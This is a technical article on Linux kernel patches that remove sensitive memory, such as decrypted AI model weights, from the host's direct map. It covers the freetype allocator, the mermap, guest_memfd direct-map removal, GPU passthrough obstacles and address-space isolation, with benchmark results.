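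The allocator already sorts free memory in a way that can be extended. It divides physical memory into pageblocks, normally 2 MB each on x86 servers, and labels each block with a migratetype, which mainly records whether the kernel can move the pages in that block. The allocator keeps separate lists of free pages for each migratetype, which helps it keep immovable pages together.

Jackman adds a set of flags to this label and calls the result a freetype. The first flag marks a block as missing from the direct map. A block can then be, for example, both immovable and hidden, and the allocator can find its free pages as quickly as any others.

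Kernel code asks for a hidden page by setting an option called ALLOC_UNMAPPED. The procedure in Jackman (2026), in *mm/page_alloc*, is as follows:

1. The allocator looks for a free page in the blocks that are already hidden. If it finds one, it returns that page, with no change to the direct map and no flush.
2. If there is none, it takes an entire free block that is still in the direct map, preferably one with the right migratetype.
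3. It releases the lock on its lists of free pages. During a flush, a core waits for the others to respond, and if one of them needed that lock, the machine could hang.
4. It marks the whole block as not present in the direct map. If a 1 GB entry covers the block, the kernel has to split that entry, but it can leave a 2 MB entry in one piece.
5. It flushes the block's direct-map addresses from the TLBs, once for all 512 pages.
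6. It changes the block's freetype, returns the page that the caller wanted, and puts the other 511 on the list of hidden free pages.

The next 511 requests can therefore finish at the first step. This also limits fragmentation, because each block is contiguous. The hidden pages of a 1 GiB buffer would come from about 512 blocks, even if those blocks were scattered across the machine's memory.

The allocator can also put a free hidden block back into the direct map when the kernel runs short of ordinary pages. It overwrites the entire block with zeros before handing any of it out. If the kernel can't change the direct map because it has no memory for a new page table, it undoes the change and returns the block to its old list.

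Rapoport's 2023 flag kept hidden pages in a separate cache on top of the allocator. Jackman considers this too limited because he hopes the kernel will eventually hide most of the memory that programs use, and at that scale hidden pages would need everything the allocator can do for ordinary ones. The current patches support only part of this. Hidden pages must be immovable, and the kernel skips hidden blocks during compaction, when it moves pages to create larger free areas.

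### Brief mappings for hidden pages

memfd_secret currently relies on the kernel to zero each page before hiding it. That order no longer works if the page comes from a supply of hidden pages, and putting each page back for a moment would bring back the flushes.

Jackman's answer is the mermap, short for "ephemeral mapping". Each process gets a small range of addresses that only the kernel can use and that doesn't appear in other processes' page tables. To fill a hidden page, the kernel maps it into this range, writes to it through the new address and then removes the mapping. Only the core that requested the mapping can access it. Linux already has a function for short-lived mappings, kmap_local_page, but every core can access those, as LWN.net explained in its *Leading items* of May 2026. The mermap can also map several pages at once. Requests for a mapping can fail, so kernel code has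 to handle that case.

The mermap gets much of its speed by not flushing the TLB when it removes a mapping. The old translation can stay in that core's TLB until the kernel flushes it, just before reusing the address for another page. This keeps the kernel from reading the wrong page by mistake, but it leaves a possible leak. Suppose the kernel clears an attacker's hidden page through the mermap of the attacker's process. The attacker then releases the page, and the allocator gives it to a loader, which decrypts weights into it. If the old translation is still in a TLB, the attacker could try to make the processor speculatively read the weights through it.

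The kernel can prevent this by flushing before it frees the page. At the 2026 summit, Jackman was considering making the code that requested the page responsible for the flush, though he admitted that this wasn't the best design. To catch missed flushes, Liam Howlett proposed an automatic check based on the kernel's tool for finding locking errors. Hildenbrand asked whether each page could be marked as needing a flush, but Linux has almost no room left for new marks on pages.

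Ordinary memory has avoided this problem because the direct map was always there. In a May 2026 exchange that Jackman quotes, Babka explained that the kernel doesn't flush the direct map when it frees a page. Only the kernel can use those addresses, so a program can't exploit them unless the kernel has a suitable bug or the processor has a flaw like Meltdown, which let programs read kernel memory. The mermap's addresses are also reserved for the kernel, but Jackman warns that a process may be able to leak the contents of its own mermap through the processor's side channels. He therefore lets the kernel use the mermap only for pages that belong to the current process. This restriction matters little for a weight loader, which already has the plaintext.

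In the July version, Jackman moved the zeroing from the allocator to the page-cache code, which clears hidden pages when it receives them and again before it frees them. Currently, weights from a crashed loader have to reappear in the direct map before the kernel erases them. That would no longer be necessary if the page-cache code clears hidden pages through the mermap.

The speed gain for memfd_secret is less certain. In the cover letter to his March version, Jackman wrote that the change would stop memfd_secret from fragmenting the direct map but would not reduce its flushing, because his simple method flushes the mermap separately. He knew of no use of memfd_secret where speed mattered, and asked to hear about any that would benefit. A staging buffer for a large model is a good candidate.

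### The Firecracker benchmark

Jackman tested the design on virtual machines, using Firecracker's own performance tests on a server with an Intel Sapphire Rapids processor. The test measures how long it takes to fill a guest's memory through the write() system call, so it uses both the supply of hidden pages and the mermap. He compared three kernels and ran the test 30 times on each. All of them included Amazon's patches for hiding guest memory:

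| Kernel | Average | Fastest run | Slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's patches alone, with a flush for each page removed | 1.04 s | 1.02 s | 1.10 s |
| With Jackman's supply of hidden pages and the mermap | 313 ms | 299 ms | 343 ms |
| With flushing switched off | 326 ms | 308 ms | 333 ms |

The new design cut the time by 70%. It was slightly faster than the kernel that never flushed, which should be the fastest possible, but Jackman attributes the difference to noise. For this workload, then, hiding pages safely takes almost no longer than hiding them without flushing.

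The difference between the groups is far larger than the variation within them, so the result is convincing for this test. It is harder to apply to weights. Jackman didn't state how much memory the guest had, so the time per page can't be calculated, and he ran the test on one machine with an earlier version of the patches. The test also covers only guest_memfd. A loader that decrypts into memfd_secret pages takes a page fault for each one, whereas write() can fill many pages in a single call. Even without any flushes, the loader's 34 million faults would still take about 17 seconds under the assumption above.

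### Objections and progress

Reviewers have mostly accepted the aim but questioned how the patches fit into the allocator. Babka, quoted in Jackman's reply, found a practical weakness in the March version. To hide more memory, the allocator needs an entire free block, which a long-running server may not have. The kernel could create one by compaction, but it doesn't normally try that for a single-page request, so the request might fail on a machine with plenty of free memory. A patch in the July version makes the kernel always try compaction for hidden pages.

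Other developers objected to the interface. Jackman had first reused the name __GFP_UNMAPPED, which belongs to a family of options that code throughout the kernel can set when it asks for memory. Few bits remain for new options, and developers have been trying to use fewer of these options. Gregory Price was equally wary of adding a new function for hidden pages, because other developers would then want one for every special case, and each addition makes the allocator harder to test and easier to misuse. Jackman replied that these options are meant to describe the page itself, and that "hidden" does so. He still gave way in July and switched to ALLOC_UNMAPPED, which does the same job but is available only to the kernel's memory-management code.

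The size of the work may be the biggest obstacle. In October 2025, Hansen asked Jackman to split up the patch that introduced freetypes in an earlier series, because it mixed routine renaming with new behaviour. At the 2026 summit, Jackman said a lack of reviews was holding him back and admitted his patch sets were dauntingly large. In early July, Jackman (2026, *KVM*) listed the pieces guest_memfd would need for efficient hiding and thought it would be too much to put them all in one series. The series he posted three weeks later still touched 51 files and added about 2,800 lines.

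That version, from July 26, 2026, appears to be the latest. Linux does not appear to have merged freetypes, ALLOC_UNMAPPED or the mermap by December. Brodsky's abstract for the October conference listed the March version among several proposals for reducing fragmentation. He also asked whether the page allocator should handle hidden pages, or whether separate code such as memfd_secret should keep managing its own.

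## Hiding a virtual machine's memory from its host

A loader that uses memfd_secret has to keep every key and every copy of the plaintext inside its hidden buffer. If the serving process runs in a virtual machine, the operator can instead hide all of the machine's memory from the host kernel. This covers the page cache, the decryption library's working memory, the keys and the staging buffer, so the loader needs no changes.

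This is possible because the processor translates a guest's addresses twice. The guest's own page tables turn a virtual address into a guest physical address, which is a position in the guest's RAM. A second set of tables, which KVM maintains in the host's Linux kernel, turns that into a real physical address. Neither translation uses the host's direct map, so the guest still runs normally after the host removes the guest's pages from that map. A separate program on the host, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), such as Firecracker or QEMU, starts the guest and emulates its disks and other devices.

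The guest kernel's own direct map still includes the weights, so a bug in that kernel exposes them just as it would on a physical server. Hiding the guest's memory from the host protects against attacks on the host, such as a hostile virtual machine on the same server making the host kernel read memory speculatively, or a program exploiting a bug in the host kernel.

### Earlier designs

Exclusive page-frame ownership (XPFO) assigns every physical page to either the kernel or a user program, never both. Kemerlis, Polychronakis and Keromytis proposed it in 2014 to stop an attack they had named ret2dir, in which a program fills its own memory with malicious data, then exploits a kernel bug to make the kernel use that data through the direct map. This bypasses the processor features that stop the kernel from using user addresses. Under XPFO, the kernel removes a page's direct-map entry when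 it allocates the page to a program. It restores the entry temporarily whenever it needs the page's contents, and fully when the program frees the page. A guest's RAM is normally part of its VMM's memory, so XPFO would remove it from the direct map too. Developers posted Linux patches between 2016 and 2019, but the repeated TLB flushes made some workloads much slower, and Linux never adopted them.

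Process-local memory hides what the kernel stores about a guest. When a guest stops running, KVM saves its registers, which may contain parts of a key, in kernel memory. Kernel addresses normally map to the same memory in every process, so the kernel can reach the saved registers while working for any guest. In 2019 Marius Hillenbrand of Amazon proposed a region of kernel addresses that maps to different memory in each process. KVM would put the saved registers in pages mapped only in that region of the VMM's page tables, with no entry in the direct map. The kernel would then have no address for them while working for another guest's VMM. The mermap needs such a region, which Jackman made for x86 by extending a small per-process area that Linux already had.

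In 2022, Xia and colleagues described a secret-free hypervisor, which keeps mapped only what is safe to leave mapped all the time, such as its own code. This approach doesn't require identifying which secrets to hide. They built it in Xen, a hypervisor that runs underneath every operating system on the machine. When Xen handles a request from one guest, it maps only the memory it needs for that request. If the processor speculates, it can't reach another guest's data because the page tables have no entry for it. Amazon's Firecracker team also calls its Linux effort "secret-free", which includes hiding guest memory.

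### From memfd_secret to guest_memfd

Cloud providers became interested in hiding guest memory because researchers kept finding new transient-execution attacks. *Removing guest memory from the host kernel's direct map* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2024) explains that each attack needs its own patch, which often slows the system considerably. Amazon already had ways to hide guest memory in its own kernels by March 2024, when Gowans asked how to do it in mainline Linux.

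Developers had added guest_memfd in Linux 6.8 for encrypted virtual machines, so at that time it kept guest memory away from the VMM but left it in the direct map. Amazon needed the reverse, with guest memory out of the direct map but accessible to the VMM for emulating disks and network cards. Christopherson recommended guest_memfd anyway because it separates the guest's mappings from the VMM's. The guest can use memory that the VMM has never mapped, and in principle the host could map the same memory in 1 GB pages for the guest and 4 KB pages for the VMM.

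KVM also has to read guest memory at times. Roy (2024), in *Unmapping guest_memfd from Direct Map*, considered three ways to allow this. The guest could explicitly share the pages that KVM needs, KVM could use the VMM's mapping, or KVM could put a page back into the direct map whenever it had to read that page. Roy chose to put pages back because reviewers had rejected using the VMM's mapping.

In Roy's first tests, on a server with 64 cores, throughput on a virtual disk fell from about 600 MB/s to about 50 MB/s. He traced the loss to the kernel function he had used to change the direct map, which also flushed the processor's data caches. With a function that skips those flushes, he could no longer measure any slowdown from changing the direct map. That function also skips the TLB flush, which led to the later argument about stale translations. Putting pages back in the direct map also left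 a gap in the protection, but Roy considered it acceptable because KVM would mostly restore pages that contain the guest's page tables, clock data or kernel code.

By February 2025 Roy had switched to the VMM's mapping. Other developers were adding a way for a VMM to map guest_memfd files, and KVM already used the VMM's addresses for nearly all its access to guest memory. He found only two exceptions. One was the code that fills in the second set of page tables, but with guest_memfd this code looks up pages by file and offset. The other was a clock feature that guests can boot without.

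### When pages leave the direct map and return

The VMM asks for hidden memory by setting GUEST_MEMFD_FLAG_NO_DIRECT_MAP when it creates the guest_memfd file. In the patch that Roy wrote and his colleague Nikita Kalyazin posted in March 2026, a page goes through these steps:

1. The guest or the VMM touches the page for the first time, which causes a fault that the host handles.
2. KVM gets a page for that position in the file and fills it with zeros through the direct map.
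3. KVM removes the page's direct-map entry and records that it has done so.
4. The host adds the page to the guest's second set of tables or to the VMM's page table, depending on which of them touched it.
5. When the file releases the page, KVM restores the direct-map entry and the kernel can use the page for something else.

KVM does not overwrite the page in the last step. The weights of a guest that has shut down therefore remain in the host's direct map until the kernel reuses the memory, unless the administrator has configured the host kernel to clear pages as it frees them. The guest should erase its keys and staging buffer before it shuts down, but a guest that crashes can't. memfd_secret clears its pages on release. Jackman's July code would do the same for any file with hidden pages, though he doubts that anyone will want this for files other than memfd_secret's.

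KVM also sets a general flag on the file, AS_NO_DIRECT_MAP, which Roy wants to use instead of the separate checks for memfd_secret. The flag stops the kernel from pinning the file's pages, and from reading them when it looks for build IDs, which profiling tools use to recognise programs. Linux already had a flag for inaccessible guest memory, but guest_memfd sets it on all its files, including some that contain memory a guest shares with its host. The kernel should still be able to pin that shared memory.

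So far, the property applies only to 4 KB pages. The guest_memfd flag is also unavailable for encrypted virtual machines, where the processor keeps the host from reading private memory.

### Loading the guest and emulating its devices

Before the guest starts, the VMM maps the file into its own address space and copies in the guest's kernel. It can do this after the host kernel has removed the pages from the direct map, because it writes through its own mapping.

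KVM uses the same mapping to emulate devices. When the guest writes to a register of an emulated network card, for example, the processor stops the guest and hands control to KVM because no RAM exists at that address. On x86, KVM may then have to read the guest's current instruction to learn what the guest was trying to write. It copies the instruction through the VMM's addresses, using the routines that system calls use to copy data from a process.

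Corbet describes the result as moving the mapping from the kernel's address space to that of one process. When a hostile guest attacks the host kernel, the kernel is using the page tables of that guest's VMM, which have no entries for other guests' memory. Removing guest memory from the direct map blocks roughly 60% of speculative-execution issues, according to *Direct Map Removal Support for guest_memfd* (Kalyazin, 2026).

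The VMM can still read all of the guest's memory. An attacker who takes over the VMM can get the weights, and so can an administrator who can attach a debugger to it and make it copy them out. *The state of guest_memfd* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Hildenbrand made a similar point at a 2025 developers' summit, saying that removing the memory from the direct map offers some protection but doesn't make it truly confidential.

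Disk and network data also pass through host memory on their way to the guest. In Roy's 2024 prototype, Firecracker copied this data through its own buffer in ordinary memory because the kernel would not pin the guest's pages. Plaintext weights read from a virtual disk are therefore exposed on the host before they reach hidden memory. An encrypted weight file avoids this if the guest decrypts it. Full-disk encryption is not enough for memfd_secret, but it works here if the guest's kernel does the decrypting, because the plaintext is then in the guest's page cache, which is part of the hidden RAM.

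### The dispute over where removal belongs

In Kalyazin's April 2026 version, the guest_memfd code decided when each page left the direct map. Christopherson objected that a file could have AS_NO_DIRECT_MAP and still contain pages that were in the direct map, with different rules for each kind of file. The problem showed in a related patch that would let the VMM fill guest memory with write(), which is faster than copying through the VMM's mapping. The kernel would copy the data through the direct map and then remove the page from it, so the VMM could write to each page only once. To change the contents with write() later, the VMM would probably have to free the page and start again.

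Christopherson asked why the page cache could not manage direct-map entries for every kind of file, removing each page's entry when it added the page to a file and restoring the entry when it took the page out. Kernel code could then always assume that the pages of such a file were missing from the direct map, and would have to create a temporary mapping to access one. He accepted that this might make write() much slower, but he wanted a complete plan for both features before Linux merged either.

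Frank van der Linden supported the change because he had a use for guest memory that had never been in the direct map. Kalyazin was leaving Amazon, and Itazuri took over the patches in May (*Direct Map Removal Support for guest_memfd*, 2026). Two days later, Itazuri agreed to move the removal into the page cache and drop KVM's record of which pages it had hidden. This settled the design dispute, but practical problems remained.

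When Jackman built a prototype, everything worked except zeroing, because KVM clears a page after the page cache has supplied it, when the page is already hidden. He proposed that KVM clear the page through the mermap, which made the guest_memfd work depend on another large set of unmerged patches. Ackerley Tng, another guest_memfd developer, was uneasy about leaving out encrypted virtual machines. Encryption already protects their private memory, so hiding it would add little, but they also share some unencrypted memory with the host. Christopherson thought that hiding this shared memory from the direct map would be a worthwhile extra defence. He asked only that the first version's design allow it to be added later.

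The change may also remove an older obstacle. KVM can be a module, a separately loaded piece of the kernel, and the memory-management developers don't want modules to be able to change the direct map. The page cache is always part of the main kernel, so it can change the direct map without giving modules that ability.

Jackman suggested merging the memory-management changes first, with memfd_secret as their only user, although he joked that nobody cares about making memfd_secret faster. On July 10, Stoakes wrote that this seemed to be the consensus. The version of Roy's AS_NO_DIRECT_MAP patch in Jackman's series of July 26 follows that plan. In that version, the page cache hides and restores the pages, memfd_secret uses the new code, and the patch leaves guest_memfd for later.

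The twelfth version of Kalyazin's guest_memfd series, dated April 10, appears to be the latest complete one. As of December, Linux does not appear to have merged either that series or the page-cache version of AS_NO_DIRECT_MAP. Amazon maintains a branch of Firecracker that supports hidden guest memory. In *guest_memfd for Non-Confidential VMs and Spectre Protection* (KVM Forum, 2025), Amazon engineers described plans to use the feature. For now, an operator who wants the feature has to build a kernel with the patches.

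### Giving the guest a GPU

A guest that serves a large model usually needs direct control of a physical GPU, an arrangement called passthrough. Inside the guest, the staging buffer is ordinary memory, so the GPU driver can pin it, which it can't do with memfd_secret memory. But the driver gives guest physical addresses to the GPU, and the host's IOMMU has to translate them into host physical addresses. The driver can use any of the guest's pages without notifying the VMM, so the VMM has the host kernel enter all of the guest's RAM into the IOMMU's tables.

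Linux has two interfaces for giving a device access to a guest's memory, the older VFIO and the newer iommufd, and QEMU's *IOMMUFD BACKEND usage with VFIO* describes support for both. Normally the VMM passes the kernel a range of its own virtual addresses, and the kernel pins the pages behind them. AS_NO_DIRECT_MAP forbids this pinning, so the request should fail for a guest_memfd file with hidden pages. Kalyazin's April series changes neither interface. The obstacle is in the kernel's software, because the IOMMU needs only the physical location of each page and doesn't use the direct map. Developers have discussed several ways around it but haven't settled on one.

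VFIO already accepts one kind of memory that it can't pin, VM_PFNMAP mappings, in which the kernel works with bare physical page numbers and ignores its usual records for each page. According to slides from a guest_memfd developers' call (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025), VFIO can map such memory but iommufd cannot, and guest_memfd would need a way to force pages out of the IOMMU. The developers were considering these mappings for guest_memfd files with large pages, but later agreed that such files must support pinning too.

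The VMM could also identify the memory by file and offset instead of by its own addresses. Kevin Tian suggested this in 2024 for some encrypted virtual machines. Kardashevskiy (2025) wrote a patch for it in *iommufd*. He called the patch a workaround and posted a new version in February 2026. The patch gets the pages from guest_memfd and doesn't pin them, on the grounds that guest_memfd already keeps them in place.

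If the VMM freed part of the file, the IOMMU's tables would still point to the freed pages, which the kernel might already have given to another program. The GPU could then read or overwrite that program's data. Kardashevskiy, in *iommufd*, left it to the VMM to prevent this. Christopherson called that "a non-starter" because the kernel can't trust the VMM to behave correctly. Jason Gunthorpe, an engineer at NVIDIA, suggested that guest_memfd notify iommufd when the VMM frees pages that a device can still reach, and that iommufd then unmap the whole region. Christopherson thought this would probably be good enough if developers documented it from the start.

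The discussion then turned to encrypted virtual machines, which switch pages between private and shared use. The consequences of switching differ on Intel, AMD and Arm hardware. Gunthorpe saw no easy solution for Intel and said he would think about it. An ordinary guest with hidden memory doesn't switch pages like this, so Gunthorpe's remedy might be enough for it, but no one appears to have posted a patch for that case.

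Kardashevskiy's patch also shows why it matters where the kernel removes pages from the direct map. His code takes pages from the file without going through either of the points where Kalyazin's version removes them. If the two were combined, a page the GPU had written to would stay in the direct map until the guest's processor or the VMM touched it. Removing the page from the direct map in the page cache code would hide it before the GPU could reach it.

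In July 2026, David Woodhouse tried a different approach, using guest memory that the kernel's page allocator doesn't manage. A separate provider supplies the memory, and iommufd receives it as a dma-buf, a Linux object for sharing memory between devices. He chose dma-buf because iommufd can already take pages away from a dma-buf. In one of his tests, an NVMe drive reads and writes guest memory by DMA. Woodhouse described the code as an early proof of concept, written largely by AI.

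This could suit a GPU server well. The operator can set aside its memory for one guest in 1 GB blocks, and if this is done before Linux builds the direct map, the kernel has nothing to remove or flush. With Kalyazin's patches, the kernel would have to hide every 4 KB page of the guest, because the IOMMU needs all of them. A guest with 1 TiB of RAM has about 268 million such pages, which would take one thread about 90 minutes to prepare at the 20 microseconds per page assumed earlier as a worst case. One flush per 2 MB, as in Jackman's allocator, would cut that to between two and three minutes.

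Tng suggested reversing Woodhouse's design, so that the provider creates a plain dma-buf and the VMM passes it to both the IOMMU and guest_memfd. Woodhouse liked the idea and said he would try it. Until Linux accepts one of these approaches, an operator who assigns a GPU in the usual way has to back the guest with memory that the host can pin, which leaves the weights in the host's direct map.

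## How address-space isolation works

The kernel will not pin memfd_secret pages or hidden guest memory because they are missing from the direct map. Address-space isolation (ASI), which engineers at Google have worked on since about 2020, leaves the direct map complete. It adds a second set of page tables that omits the sensitive pages, and the kernel runs on those tables until it has to access an omitted page. ASI can therefore cover ordinary buffers, including pinned ones, without changes to the program that owns them, but it protects only against flaws in the processor.

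### Why speculation stops at a page fault

*Address Space Isolation (ASI)*, the slides of a 2020 talk by Weisse, Shahid and colleagues, describes problems with each of the usual defences against transient-execution attacks. Instructions that halt speculation are extremely slow if the kernel uses them everywhere. Traces of secrets collect in so many places in a processor that defenders have to keep finding and closing off new ones. The kernel can wipe its caches before an attacker's program runs, but the attacker can get the kernel to run code that fills them with secrets again.

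Wiping would be practical if the kernel could detect when it was actually using a secret. Suppose a kernel function checks that an index lies inside an array before it reads the element. An attacker trains the processor to predict that the check will pass, then supplies an index far outside the array. The processor reads whatever is at that address before it finishes the check. With the full direct map, that address could be in a page of someone else's weights.

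If the page tables in use have no entry for the address, the read gets no data. The processor records a page fault but raises it only if the program reaches that instruction. Here the check fails, so the processor discards both the instruction and the fault. The kernel's page-fault routine runs only for reads that the kernel's code actually makes, and Weisse and colleagues use it to start the cleanup.

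### Switching to the full address space and back

The unrestricted address space is the normal one, with everything mapped. Jackman's *[PATCH RFC 00/11] mm* (2025) describes the restricted address space as just like it, "but with holes in it". Both use the same virtual addresses, so kernel code can run in either without checking which one is active.

The draft documentation that Jackman, in *[PATCH 00/21] mm*, posted in September 2025 starts from a defence that would stop most known attacks of this kind but is too slow for most uses. The kernel would clear the branch predictor, the part of the processor that guesses where a program will go next, every time a program or guest entered the kernel. It would clear the caches and other buffers on every return. It would also turn off simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets two programs share one core and its caches. ASI does the same things,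 but only when the kernel needs sensitive memory. A system call goes as follows:

1. The program makes the call, and the processor enters the kernel in the restricted address space.
2. If the kernel can finish without touching sensitive memory, it returns to the program with no clean-up at all. Most calls should end here.
3. If the kernel touches a sensitive page, the processor raises a page fault. The fault routine clears the branch predictor, which the program may have trained, and pauses whatever is running on the core's other hardware thread.
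4. The routine switches the processor to the unrestricted page tables. The instruction that faulted runs again and succeeds.
5. Before returning to the program, the kernel switches back to the restricted tables. It then clears the caches and buffers that might contain traces of secrets, and lets the other hardware thread continue.

The kernel clears the branch predictor before switching to the full page tables, so an attacker's training is erased before the secrets become accessible. It clears the caches after switching away from the full tables, so the secrets can't be loaded back into the caches before the program resumes.

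Linux normally marks kernel translations as global, so they stay in the TLB when the processor changes page tables. A global translation for a page of weights would therefore still work after the switch back to the restricted address space. One of the September patches prevents this by stopping the kernel from using global translations when ASI is on.

KVM enters the restricted address space just before it starts a guest virtual machine. When the guest stops for KVM to handle something, KVM stays in the restricted address space and switches to the full kernel address space only if it faults.

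The necessary clean-up also depends on who was running before and who runs next. Jackman (2025), in *Let’s merge ASI*, a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference that December, worked through several cases:

| Transition | What the kernel clears | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From a process's system call to the full address space | Branch predictor | The process may have trained it to attack the kernel |
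| From the kernel back to that process | Caches and buffers | They may hold traces of any data the kernel used |
| From a VMM to an unrelated process | Both | Either could attack the other |
| From a VMM to its guest | Caches and buffers | They may hold the VMM's data |
| From a guest to its VMM | Branch predictor | The guest may have trained it to attack the VMM |

The last case covers VMSCAPE, an attack published in 2025 in which a guest manipulates predictions inside its own VMM. Jackman had shared patches with this rule before the attack became public. The clean-up provided the protection. Removing pages from the kernel's address space would not have helped, because a VMM has its own mapping of the memory it uses.

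Pausing the other hardware thread is planned but not yet implemented. *Address Space Isolation*, Jackman's slides from September 2024, notes that simultaneous multithreading (SMT) left the tested systems vulnerable throughout, and his 2025 roadmap puts the pause near the end. Until the pause is implemented, an attacker on the same core could watch shared caches while the kernel has everything mapped, unless the operator turns SMT off or keeps untrusted programs off that core.

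### Which pages count as sensitive

Jackman (2024) defines nonsensitive memory as memory that is acceptable to leak, even if it belongs to a privileged component. The kernel can't determine from a page's contents whether it is sensitive, so it decides when it allocates the page. Kernel code requests memory by passing a set of flags to the allocator, and the set called GFP_USER generally means that the memory is for a user program. Jackman (2024), in *[16/26] mm* added __GFP_SENSITIVE to that set. The restricted address space excludes pages allocated with this flag and includes all others.

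This covers most of the places where weights are stored in host memory. In the LWN.net comment *sensitive*, bjackman (2025) explained that the rule applies to both file pages and anonymous user pages, the ordinary memory that a program allocates for itself. The page cache is therefore sensitive whether it contains encrypted weights or, with full-disk encryption, plaintext. The loader's decryption buffer and any keys in the loader's memory are also sensitive.

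The weights are still mapped at user addresses in the process that loaded them, and that process's restricted address space includes those addresses. The kernel can therefore copy data to and from the process without a fault, as long as it uses the process's user addresses. A hostile program on the same server has different page tables, which map the weights neither at its own user addresses nor in the direct map.

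Pinning doesn't change a page's class. Neither the 2024 patch nor the September 2025 series modifies the kernel's pinning code, which works on pages that already have a class. A driver can pin a sensitive staging buffer as usual and give its address to the GPU. The GPU's transfer uses neither set of kernel page tables, so it doesn't cause a fault or a switch between them.

Memory that a driver allocates itself can be sensitive or nonsensitive, depending on the flags the driver passes. A driver that requests general kernel memory gets nonsensitive pages. When a loader decrypts weights into ordinary unpinned memory, the GPU driver copies them through its own pinned buffer, which could expose them if that buffer's pages are nonsensitive. A loader can avoid this by allocating the staging buffer itself and having the driver pin it.

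Jackman acknowledged other gaps. The rule doesn't cover data from a program or a guest that can end up on the kernel's stack. His draft documentation classifies keys as sensitive if an attacker could use them to steal user data, but the patches don't find and mark every such key. For instance, the kernel's key for full-disk encryption would normally be in general kernel memory.

Developers have disagreed about whether to protect everything by default. In 2020 Weisse and colleagues argued for an allowlist, which treats every page as sensitive unless someone has marked it safe. Jackman (2024), in *[PATCH 00/26] Address Space Isolation (ASI) 2024*, agreed that this was more secure but preferred to start with a denylist, because with an allowlist any small change to the kernel could make it touch unmarked pages more often and suddenly slow down a production server. In his slides that September,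 he conceded that the denylist was "obviously not watertight", though he thought it probably prevented all existing attacks.

The denylist is a reasonable start for a weight buffer because the biggest secret is in the class it covers. The keys are a weaker point because an attacker who already has the encrypted file needs only one missed copy of the master key to decrypt it.

### Moving pages between the classes

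A page can change class when the kernel frees it and allocates it again. Before giving a program a page that held kernel data, the kernel has to remove the page from the restricted page tables and flush the TLBs. Before reusing a program's page for its own data, the kernel has to overwrite the page with zeros and only then map it into the restricted address space, or the program's old data would become visible there.

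The 2024 patch did this in the simplest way Jackman could find. It put freed kernel pages in a queue and removed them from the restricted tables one by one in the background. If the queue grew too long, the machine could run out of usable memory while many freed pages were still waiting to be processed. He called the solution silly, and a month later found that he had also left out the code that starts the background work, so the pages never became available again. The condition for zeroing reused pages also appears to be inverted, so that the kernel would zero them for this purpose only when ASI was off.

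By 2025 Jackman had moved the classes into the page allocator, grouping memory by block, as he later proposed for hidden pages. Jackman (2025), in *[PATCH 06/21] mm/page_alloc*, also marks all memory as sensitive at boot. A program that allocates a weight buffer should then usually get pages already missing from the restricted tables, without the flushes that memfd_secret needs.

This design also helps when a loader crashes before erasing its buffer. The freed pages still contain the weights, but they stay sensitive, and the kernel zeroes them before mapping any of them into the restricted address space.

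### A deliberate read still succeeds

If an attacker uses a kernel bug to read a memfd_secret page through the direct map, the read fails, probably crashing the kernel. Under ASI, the same read raises a page fault, the kernel clears the branch predictor and switches to the full address space, and the read then returns the weights. The fault handler can't distinguish a read the programmer intended from one an attacker caused, because kernel code issued both.

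Jackman made the same distinction when Konrad Rzeszutek Wilk of Oracle asked whether removing guest memory from the direct map would achieve much the same with fewer changes. Jackman supported that work and guessed that it would also stop some software exploits, "while ASI only helps with HW vulns". But removing guest memory from the direct map requires changes to the VMM and doesn't protect ordinary processes, which most Linux users rely on.

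| | memfd_secret | Address-space isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative read through the direct map | Gets no data | Gets no data while the kernel is in the restricted address space |
| Read caused by a kernel bug | Fails | Succeeds after a switch |
| Pinning for a GPU | Refused | Works |
| Changes to the program | Must request hidden memory | None |
| Main overhead | A TLB flush for each page it hides | Clean-up when the kernel touches sensitive memory |
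| Available in mainline Linux | Since 5.14 | No |

An operator could combine memfd_secret with address-space isolation (ASI). The September series copies changes in the direct map to the restricted tables, so a memfd_secret page is missing from both address spaces. A loader could keep the master key in a single hidden page, which needs no pinning, and put the weights in an ordinary pinned buffer that ASI covers. A kernel bug could still expose the weights while they wait for the GPU, but the key would be harder to reach.

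### From guests to ordinary programs

The 2020 design separated guests from one another. Junaid Shahid posted a fuller version in 2022. Jackman's 26 patches of July 2024 were a reduced form of that version and again defended only against malicious guests. He left out features that would have made it faster, such as a class of memory that could be mapped in only one guest's restricted address space.

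Jackman had no benchmarks ready for the 2024 patches, but he reported that Google's internal version slowed every end-to-end measure by less than 5%, and often by less than 1%. An earlier public branch had slowed a single guest running the Redis database by under 5%, similar to the slowdown from Safe RET, a defence against one particular flaw in AMD processors. He warned that this test was not rigorous. In September he showed a similar result from a different benchmark on an AMD Zen 2 machine.

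Jackman (2025) recalls in *Address Space Isolation is ready* that the kernel's x86 maintainers told him at the 2024 Plumbers conference that they weren't really interested in a version that worked only for KVM. Such a version would protect against guests, but the maintainers would still have had to write and maintain a separate fix for each new processor flaw to stop attacks from ordinary programs. Support beyond KVM also matters for model weights, because many operators run the serving process directly on the host.

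In January 2025 Jackman posted a version that treated ordinary processes as possible attackers. It worked, but throughput in a test of 4 KB file reads fell by 70% on a server with an Intel Sapphire Rapids processor. Because file pages are treated as sensitive, read() calls repeatedly triggered a fault, an address-space switch and a cleanup, even though the program was entitled to read the data.

Jackman (2025), in *Re*, describes the remedy he tested that August, an early form of the mermap. It lets read() copy a file page through a brief mapping without leaving the restricted address space. The workload that had lost 70%, random reads with the benchmark FIO on tmpfs (a file system kept in RAM), now lost 13.1%:

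| Test | ASI off | ASI on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reads from tmpfs, per second | 1,003,102 | 871,928 | 13.1% fewer |
| Compiling the kernel on the host | 34.84 s | 37.50 s | 7.6% longer |
| Compiling the kernel in a guest | 52.73 s | 55.80 s | 5.8% longer |
| Compiling on the host, without the branch-predictor flush | 35.10 s | 36.85 s | 5.0% longer |

Jackman ran the file test ten times with each setting and the first two compilations three times. The first three rows include a full flush of the branch predictor at each switch to the unrestricted address space. No known flaw requires that flush on this processor, but Jackman added it because he expects researchers to find one that will need a fix with a similar overhead. He first guessed that the remaining 5% in the last row arose because each switch also emptied the TLB, which Google's internal version avoids doing.

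The result shows that the page cache does not have to make ASI unusable, but the shortcut worked only for tmpfs. Jackman put the new code directly into tmpfs because it was the most extreme case, so files on an ordinary disk would still use the slower path. He called the numbers "kinda disappointing" and did not consider a 13% slowdown viable.

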